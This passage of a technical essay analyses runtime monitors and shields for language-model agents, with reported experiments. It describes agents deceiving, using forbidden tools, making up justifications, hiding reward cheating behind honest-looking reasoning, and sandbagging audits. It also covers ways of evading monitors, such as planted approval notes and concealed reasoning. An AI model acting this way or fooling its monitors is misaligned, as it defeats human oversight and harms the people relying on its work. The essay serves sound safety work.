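The verifier may also make mistakes. Let ε be the largest difference, over all records and statements, between its expected score and a perfect verifier's score. Suppose a perfect verifier would score a correct statement at least *c* higher than an incorrect one. Verifier errors can reduce this gap by at most 2ε, so the monitor still does best by judging correctly if ε is below *c*/2.

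The penalty must also be large enough to work despite these errors. If ε is 0.4*c*, the guaranteed penalty for a deceptive record may be only 0.2*c*, so λ must be at least five times as large. Errors on honest records also make the condition harder to satisfy. For a policy that rarely deceives, they can outweigh the penalty, and then no value of λ satisfies the condition.

### Training with the game

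Li and colleagues approximated the equilibrium by training two language models in turn. In each round, they updated the monitor several times and then the agent once. They proved that an idealised version of this procedure converges, but only under strong assumptions.

Each accusation had to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence against it, and explain how the two conflicted. A program checked that the quotations appeared in the record, and a language model judged whether they supported the accusation. The agent received a penalty only if the verifier's score was positive.

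They used three benchmarks:

- **Role-playing.** The agent plays a professional whose private work log records a past mistake or misdeed. In one case, an accountant deliberately miscalculated a client's tax returns to trigger audits, and the client asks why he was audited. Another language model judged how deceptive the answers were, and agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 480 samples.
- **Question answering.** The agent can search the web or use a forbidden tool that gives the correct answer. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right.
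- **Shopping.** The agent searches 1.18 million products for one that matches a request. Two tools that make this easier are off limits, but the reward depends only on the purchase.

The agents were Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters each, and Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns count only tasks completed without using forbidden tools.

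| Training | Deception in role-playing | Correct answers | Successful purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Task reward and general safety training | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that gives quoted evidence | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
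| Game with a trained monitor | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

Training with task rewards alone led all three agents to use the forbidden answer tool on nearly every question, up from less than 1% before training. In role-playing, the same training raised Gemma's deception rate from 88% to 93% but lowered the rate for both Qwen models.

Compared with the strongest alternative for each agent, the game reduced deception by an average of 26.0 percentage points. It raised compliant success by 15.3 points in question answering and 39.8 in shopping. The shopping gains ranged from 5 points for Qwen3-8B, which is within the reported margins of error, to 64 for Qwen3-4B. A finite set of tests also cannot establish how the agents behave elsewhere.

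Training the monitor made a large difference. With a fixed monitor that gave verdicts, deception in role-playing first fell, then rose sharply as the agent found wordings the monitor missed and training reinforced them. A trained monitor could adapt to these wordings. With the Qwen3-8B agent, a smaller 3-billion-parameter monitor achieved similar results, although the verifier still had 8 billion parameters.

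Li and colleagues estimated the verifier's error at 0.18*c* for the model they used and at up to 0.49*c* for two smaller ones, all below the limit of 0.5*c*. But they calculated these figures from average error rates, and the theorem requires the limit to hold on every record. A verifier that always rejects one kind of correct accusation breaks this condition, however rare that kind is. Without the check on quotations, the verifier approved about half of all invalid accusations, and the agent used the forbidden answer tool almost every time.

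### What the monitor's full view contributes

The monitor in this game reads the full interaction record. In the question-answering and shopping tasks, that record includes the forbidden tool calls, which the reward ignores. In role-playing, it includes the work log that describes the misdeed. The model that gives the reward in that task also receives the full record, so the difficulty is recognising a misleading answer rather than a lack of information.

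The guarantee therefore depends on narrowing the information gap, and it doesn't cover anything the record omits. Suppose the monitor could read only the payments log and carrying out a planted transfer counted as deception. After an external transfer, an accusation would be correct 5% of the time, for an average score of 0.05*c* − 0.95*c* = −0.9*c*. Reporting no deception would score −0.05*c* on average. The monitor would score best by never accusing, so the assistant would never be penalized for obeying a planted instruction.

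During training, the company could give the monitor the full text of every item and plant some instructions itself so that the verifier can check the accusations. This could make the assistant much less likely to obey outsiders. But unless the company can rule out that the assistant will ever obey them, the model must keep the transition from P to P′, and a sound monitor that reads only the log during deployment must still block all 40 external transfers.

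## Building and testing a monitor for a language-model agent

If an operator's model still contains a step from a planted instruction to a transfer, the operator needs a monitor that runs while the agent works. Reinforcement learning researchers have built such monitors, called shields, for agents that observe only part of their environment. A shield for a language-model agent can use the same method, but much of the information it needs arrives as text.

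### How a shield decides

A shield tracks the belief support using the same update as the fixed-point test. It passes an action only if the action is safe in every state in the support. An action is safe if every support that could follow it is on the test's final list, so the shield will also have a safe action at the next step. In the database migration, a shield that can refuse the job must do so at the start, because no choice is safe once the agent proposes the deletion.

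*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* defines a shield as a rule that gives a set of permitted actions for each support, and proves that an agent never enters a forbidden state if it always picks from this set. In the payments game, the set is {allow, block} at {I′} and {block} at {G′, P′}. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks from the set, so it also covers an agent run by a neural network that nobody understands.

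A shield that only avoids forbidden states may leave the agent stuck. The shields in the paper therefore also keep the agent out of dead ends, states from which it can no longer be sure of reaching its goal. The shields cannot make the agent head for the goal. If the agent keeps trying every permitted action, it will get there with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

### What the operator has to know

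Like any monitor that uses belief supports, the shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the goal is to avoid forbidden states, the model may also include transitions that never happen. These can make the supports larger, but the supports still contain the true state, so the shield stays sound, though it may block more than necessary.

If the model omits a transition that does happen, the true state can drop out of the support, and the shield's checks then don't cover it. This happened with the instruction pasted into an internal ticket. An operator who is unsure whether a transition can happen should therefore include it and accept the extra false blocks.

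The paper's guarantee for reaching a goal has a stricter condition. The model must have exactly the real transitions, because an extra one can create a way forward that doesn't exist. Suppose the model lets a clerk answer a query at any time, but the clerk has left the company. The shield may hold a payment while it waits for her answer. No money goes to a thief, but the supplier never gets paid.

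### Learning with a shield

The paper tested shields on six tasks in grid worlds. In one, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. In another, an agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The table shows results for one learning method over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. An episode can have at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
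|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The researchers faded the shield out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent met a few bad outcomes at a time and learned to avoid them. This worked much better than removing the shield all at once, but it did not eliminate violations. An operator who trains an agent with a shield should therefore keep using the shield after training.

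The shield also made learning faster in most tasks. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it had successes to learn from. The gain was smaller in the pursuit task, where a random agent escaped in about 1% of runs without a shield and 8% with one. Unshielded agents that received the belief support as an extra input often learned faster than those without it, but they still broke the rules.

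### Building a shield in parts

Computing a shield for a large model can take too long because the number of supports may grow exponentially. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* splits the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part also includes the states just across its border, where its calculation stops. Each part gets its own shield, which tracks only the possible states inside that part, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. The paper proves that the combined shields never let the agent enter a forbidden state if the parts together cover all states and allow for every possible starting state.

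For a pursuit task with 16,391 states, the computation for the whole model had not finished after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Solving the same model in parts took 1,609 seconds. The largest model solved in parts has 49,235 states, almost five times as many as the largest solved whole. The paper says its method handles models a hundred times larger than earlier methods could, but the sizes it lists support a smaller claim.

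Splitting the model made the shields more restrictive. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with the split shields, compared with 90% with a single shield. After training, 95% succeeded with either kind. Neither kind allowed any violations. The researchers chose the splits by hand to fit each task.

The proof covers only the actions that the combined shield passes, and it may pass none. Suppose an operator splits the migration so that state A falls in one part and state B in the other. The first shield passes only "allow" and the second only "block", so at the support {A, B} no choice passes both. Each part looks solvable alone, although no sound monitor exists for the whole. After combining shields, an operator has to check that every support that can arise still has at least one permitted choice.

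### Agents whose situation is described in text

A language-model agent works with requests, web pages and messages, which someone or something has to turn into states, whereas a sensor reading in a grid world is already a fixed symbol. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that must follow a company manual. In its main example, an agent books business trips under three rules. It must check the distance before booking anything, it may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km, and it may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

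They prepare the shield once for each manual:

1. A language model translates the manual into logical formulas. A second model writes test cases and says which of them comply, and a third settles any disagreements between the formulas and the test cases.
2. A program turns the formulas about the order of calls into a game in which the agent picks tool calls and its surroundings pick the results.
3. The program solves the game and marks the calls in each position. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It is progressing if it helps complete a task that is still open.

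While the agent works, another language model, the labeller, turns text into facts that the game can use. It might record a request as "Toronto to Chicago, business class, not urgent" and a reply from the distance tool as "at least 500 km". The shield then moves to the matching position in the game and blocks unsafe calls. A separate solver checks details such as the class of travel. When the shield blocks a call, it returns the rule that the call would break and suggests a permitted call.

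The suggestions matter because a refusal alone can leave an agent stuck. In a test where the traveller asked for business class without an urgent reason, an older rule-based guard blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended without any flight. Another guard, which used a language model as judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run because it wrongly required the agent to ask the user for confirmation first. Agents without any guard often made up an urgent reason once the booking tool's output showed that they needed one.

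The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed in line with the manual in all five of five attempts.

| Agent | Tasks | No shield | Shield with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) | bank | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | company operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
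| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of 4 to 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be noise. Even with the shield, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one attempt on 39% of airline tasks. The shield normally blocks the agent from stopping while a required step is missing, but in these airline, retail and operations tests it lifted that block after 25 tool calls.

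A test can also check only part of what an agent does. Anand and colleagues also tried a benchmark in which the agent looks up a patient's insurance status and then registers the patient with the result. The benchmark's simulated registration tool ignored what the agent entered and always returned the correct record, and its scoring program checked only that record. As a result, in 68% of the runs it counted as successes for one agent without a shield, the agent had entered something different from what the lookups returned. This never happened in the successful runs with the shield, but the benchmark's score could not show the difference.

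### Where a wrong label breaks the guarantee

Suppose a trip is 480 km by air, and the distance tool's reply also includes a driving distance of 560 km. If the labeller picks "at least 500 km", the shield moves to a position where it allows a flight and may even suggest one. From then on, the shield acts correctly for its position, but the agent books a forbidden flight.

*MENTOR* treats labels as facts in its game, so each label leads to one position. If the label is "long" when the true state is "short", the shield's belief support is {long}. The proof that a shield is sound requires the support to contain the true state, so the proof no longer applies after one wrong label.

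An operator can repair the guarantee by adding the labeller's possible mistakes to the model. How much permitted work this costs depends on the kind of mistake:

| Possible mistakes | Support after the label "long" | Support after the label "short" | Flights on long trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {long} | {short} | allowed |
| calls a long trip short | {long} | {short, long} | blocked if mislabelled |
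| calls a short trip long | {short, long} | {short} | all blocked |

The guarantee therefore requires only one of the two labels to be reliable, the one that releases an action. If neither label is reliable, the shield needs a source that gives the distance as a number. Sankar and colleagues' gate avoids the problem similarly, by taking its facts from a live database.

The choice of labeller made a large difference in one set of tasks. A Qwen3 agent succeeded in three out of three attempts on 80% of them with GPT-4.1 as labeller, but on only 2% to 7% with untrained open models. The agent did better with no shield than with those untrained labellers, succeeding in five out of five attempts on at least 33% of the tasks. Training a small open model on GPT-4.1's labels raised the three-attempt figure to 68%. In the retail tasks, however, the agent scored between 35% and 44% with every labeller.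 These scores count both broken rules and unfinished tasks as failures, so they don't show how often a wrong label let a forbidden action through.

For payments, a labeller that reads invoices has the same weakness as the assistant's own labels, because an outsider can plant an instruction in an invoice to call the transfer genuine.

The formulas can be wrong too, and a shield built on a mistranslated rule will enforce the wrong rule every time. If the translated rules agree with the test cases, that is evidence that the translation is right, but Anand and colleagues point out that it is not proof.

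### Predicting risk instead of ruling it out

Some dangers build up before any rule is broken. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its monitor estimates how likely the robot is to keep following the rules, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

To make the estimate, a program reduces each moment in recorded runs to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of this step is about 17%. If the robot plans to leave and its estimated chance of staying safe is 86%, a monitor with a threshold of θ = 90% adds a warning to the robot's prompt. The language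 model that controls the robot may still ignore the warning.

In household tests, warnings of this kind reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robot still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. A strict version that halted the robot reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robot completed fewer tasks. In a driving simulator with θ = 30%, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms, but it warned of one collision only 0.34 seconds ahead. Raising θ to 70% increased that warning time to almost 24 seconds.

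A shield blocks an action that could lead to harm even once in a million times, while *ProbGuard* allows it. This is more useful when a shield would have to block nearly everything or when no sound monitor exists, but the operator has to trust the estimated probabilities. Wang and Wei learned each driving model from only 30 runs, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. If an event doesn't occur in 30 independent runs, its true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

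### Whether the monitor uses what it sees

Giving a monitor more information helps only if the monitor uses it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo. Within each pair, the call and all the text around it were identical, including an instruction to make the call and an unrelated passage. In one version, the instruction came from the user and the passage from an untrusted tool result. In the other, the sources were swapped. Under the rule that only the user can authorise a call, the first version is permitted and the second is forbidden.

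A language model scored the risk of each version. Ray calculated the fraction of pairs in which the model gave the forbidden version the higher score, counting ties as half. A monitor that sees only the action must get a result of .5, because both versions in a pair have the same action.

| Judge | Forbidden version scored higher | Tie | Permitted version scored higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
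| Action only | – | all | – | .500 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | .500 |
| 3 billion parameters | 15 | 108 | 0 | .561 |
| 7 billion parameters | 116 | 6 | 1 | .967 |

The smallest model was given the source but ignored it every time. For the payments company, such a model would be no better than a monitor that sees only "transfer proposed". The largest model nearly always responded to the source. But the test only required choosing which of two versions looked riskier, whereas a working monitor has to judge a single call against a threshold. Real cases are also less clear-cut, since an outsider writes a genuine invoice too, and it may properly supply the account to pay.

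More text also gives an attacker more places to interfere. In another test, Ray kept the action the same but added a short note to the text the judges read, stating that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

Small effects of this kind add up over an episode. If calibration limits the risk to δ over *H* steps, and tampering can raise the miss rate at each step by at most η, the limit becomes δ + *H*η. With δ at 5% and η at 20 percentage points, the limit passes 100% at five steps and so guarantees nothing. To keep the original limit, the operator has to know η in advance and set a stricter threshold, which is possible only if η is less than δ/*H*.

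### What a monitor can learn from written reasoning

The agent's chain of thought is another possible source of information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when it can help. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property that the monitor looks for in the output, such as whether a transfer is forbidden. They define the uplift as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads *X* and *Z*, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only *X*. They prove that

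0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

The term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning once the prompt is known. Reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points if this term is 0.02 nats, and doesn't help if it is zero.

Reasoning can shape the output and still be useless to the monitor. The information that it carries about the output splits into two parts:

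*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

Only the first part concerns the property. Suppose the assistant uses its written reasoning to work out a payment date but chooses the account without writing about it. Its reasoning predicts the output well, but only through the second part, and gives the monitor no information about whether the transfer is forbidden. So a link between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

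Accuracy is also a weak measure when violations are rare. After external items, a monitor that always answers "genuine" is right 95% of the time, so even perfect information can add only 5 percentage points. Reasoning that raised the estimated risk of one transfer from 5% to 30% would not improve accuracy, because "genuine" would still be the more likely answer, but a company that could lose the payment would want to know about the higher risk.

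Real monitors are less accurate than the best possible one for two reasons. They may fail to predict from the agent's reasoning what it will do, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. They may also misjudge an output even when they know what it is, which is called elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of the two errors. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor removes the information gap, which can help if the agent writes in a private code. It doesn't remove elicitation error, and a line that misleads the agent may also mislead its copy.

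Training can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters solved hard mathematics problems in a setting that wrongly rewarded any negative answer. The model lost reward if a monitor reading its reasoning detected signs of cheating. It learned to write honest-looking reasoning and then give a negative answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that predicted the model's own answer reduced this behaviour and required no labelled examples of cheating. This reward targets the whole link between reasoning and output, so it may not strengthen the part that a given monitor needs.

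### Why readable reasoning can be incomplete

A written chain of thought contains only a small part of what a model computes. The model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so each one carries at most about 17 bits. To make that choice, the model calculates thousands of numbers in each of its layers. Many different internal states can therefore produce the same sentence, and a monitor that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish them.

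A monitor may be unable to tell some of the agent's internal states apart, which is harmless if all of those states lead to permitted actions. The monitor needs only enough information to separate the states that lead to forbidden actions from the rest. Clear, sensible reasoning from the agent doesn't prove that the monitor has enough information. An assistant can write "the invoice matches the order, so I will pay it" whether or not a planted line determined the account number.

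A looped language model does more computation between one written word and the next by passing its calculation through the same layers several times. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this makes the model's written reasoning less revealing. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included a correct guess by the user, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had used it.

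Their score divides the share of correct answers in which the monitor detects reliance on the guess by the minimum share that must be due to the guess. Suppose the guess raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80%. At least half of the correct answers are then due to it. If the monitor finds that the reasoning relies on the guess in a quarter of the correct answers, the score is 25/50, or 50%.

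The researchers ran a model with 1.4 billion parameters at its normal setting of four loops and again at eight. The table shows the scores when they also told the model in the prompt to conceal what had influenced it.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks changed little. Worse answers or shorter reasoning did not fully explain the drops. In some examples with more loops, the model mentioned the guess but presented it as a check on an answer it had found independently. Such an account was easy to follow, but it may have left out what determined the answer.

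Wang and colleagues also compared a monitor that read only the reasoning with one that judged the final response and one that read everything. In the three tasks where the prompt contained a condition instead of a guess, more loops made the response significantly less revealing but left the reasoning about as revealing as before, so reading the reasoning became more valuable. In the logic, science and engineering tasks, even the monitor that read everything did worse with more loops. The comparison with the response-only monitor is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's methods section says that monitor also saw the reasoning.

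Looped models as a group were not clearly harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, and all the models in the study were small. The study therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of earlier models, although some observers have speculated that Astra uses loops.

Some failures may not be visible in any single session. Suppose the payments assistant does worse work, without saying so, when the prompt describes a task as part of an audit. It completes 80% of the tasks described this way, but 90% of the same tasks when they are described differently.

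This kind of failure is hard to write as a safety objective. An agent that gives up on a difficult problem has not taken a forbidden action, and any single failure could be an honest one. The evidence is the difference between two rates, as with the faulty assistant that proposed transfers too often. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need about 200 of them under each description for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. A monitor that evaluates one session at a time never makes this comparison, so an operator has to run the same tasks under both descriptions.

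### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

Ray proposes that the makers of a runtime monitor report at least the policy and the information it relies on, the error rates at the threshold in use, how the agent reacts to blocks, and the basis of any statistical claim. The list below builds on that standard.

1. Which states does the claim count as forbidden, and does it promise that they never occur, that they occur with probability 0, or that they occur in at most some share of episodes?
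2. Which transitions does the model leave out, and what prevents each one in practice? For payments, something has to keep outside text from entering internal tickets unmarked.
3. Who can write to each source that the monitor reads? If the agent or an outsider can, does the guarantee survive a false reading?
4. If a language model labels the situation, which label releases an action, and what happens when that label is wrong?
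5. Does every action go through the monitor before it takes effect, and does the monitor ever give way, for example after a fixed number of calls?
6. If the guarantee is statistical, which past cases does it rest on, and could an attacker make future cases different?
7. What are the miss rate and the false-block rate at the threshold in use? A claim of no misses means little if the monitor blocks everything.
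8. Did the testers run the same tasks with and without the monitor, so that they could see how the agent reacts to a block?
9. Could the program that scored the tests see the facts that make an action forbidden? A scorer that reads only the payments log cannot tell a planted transfer from a genuine one.
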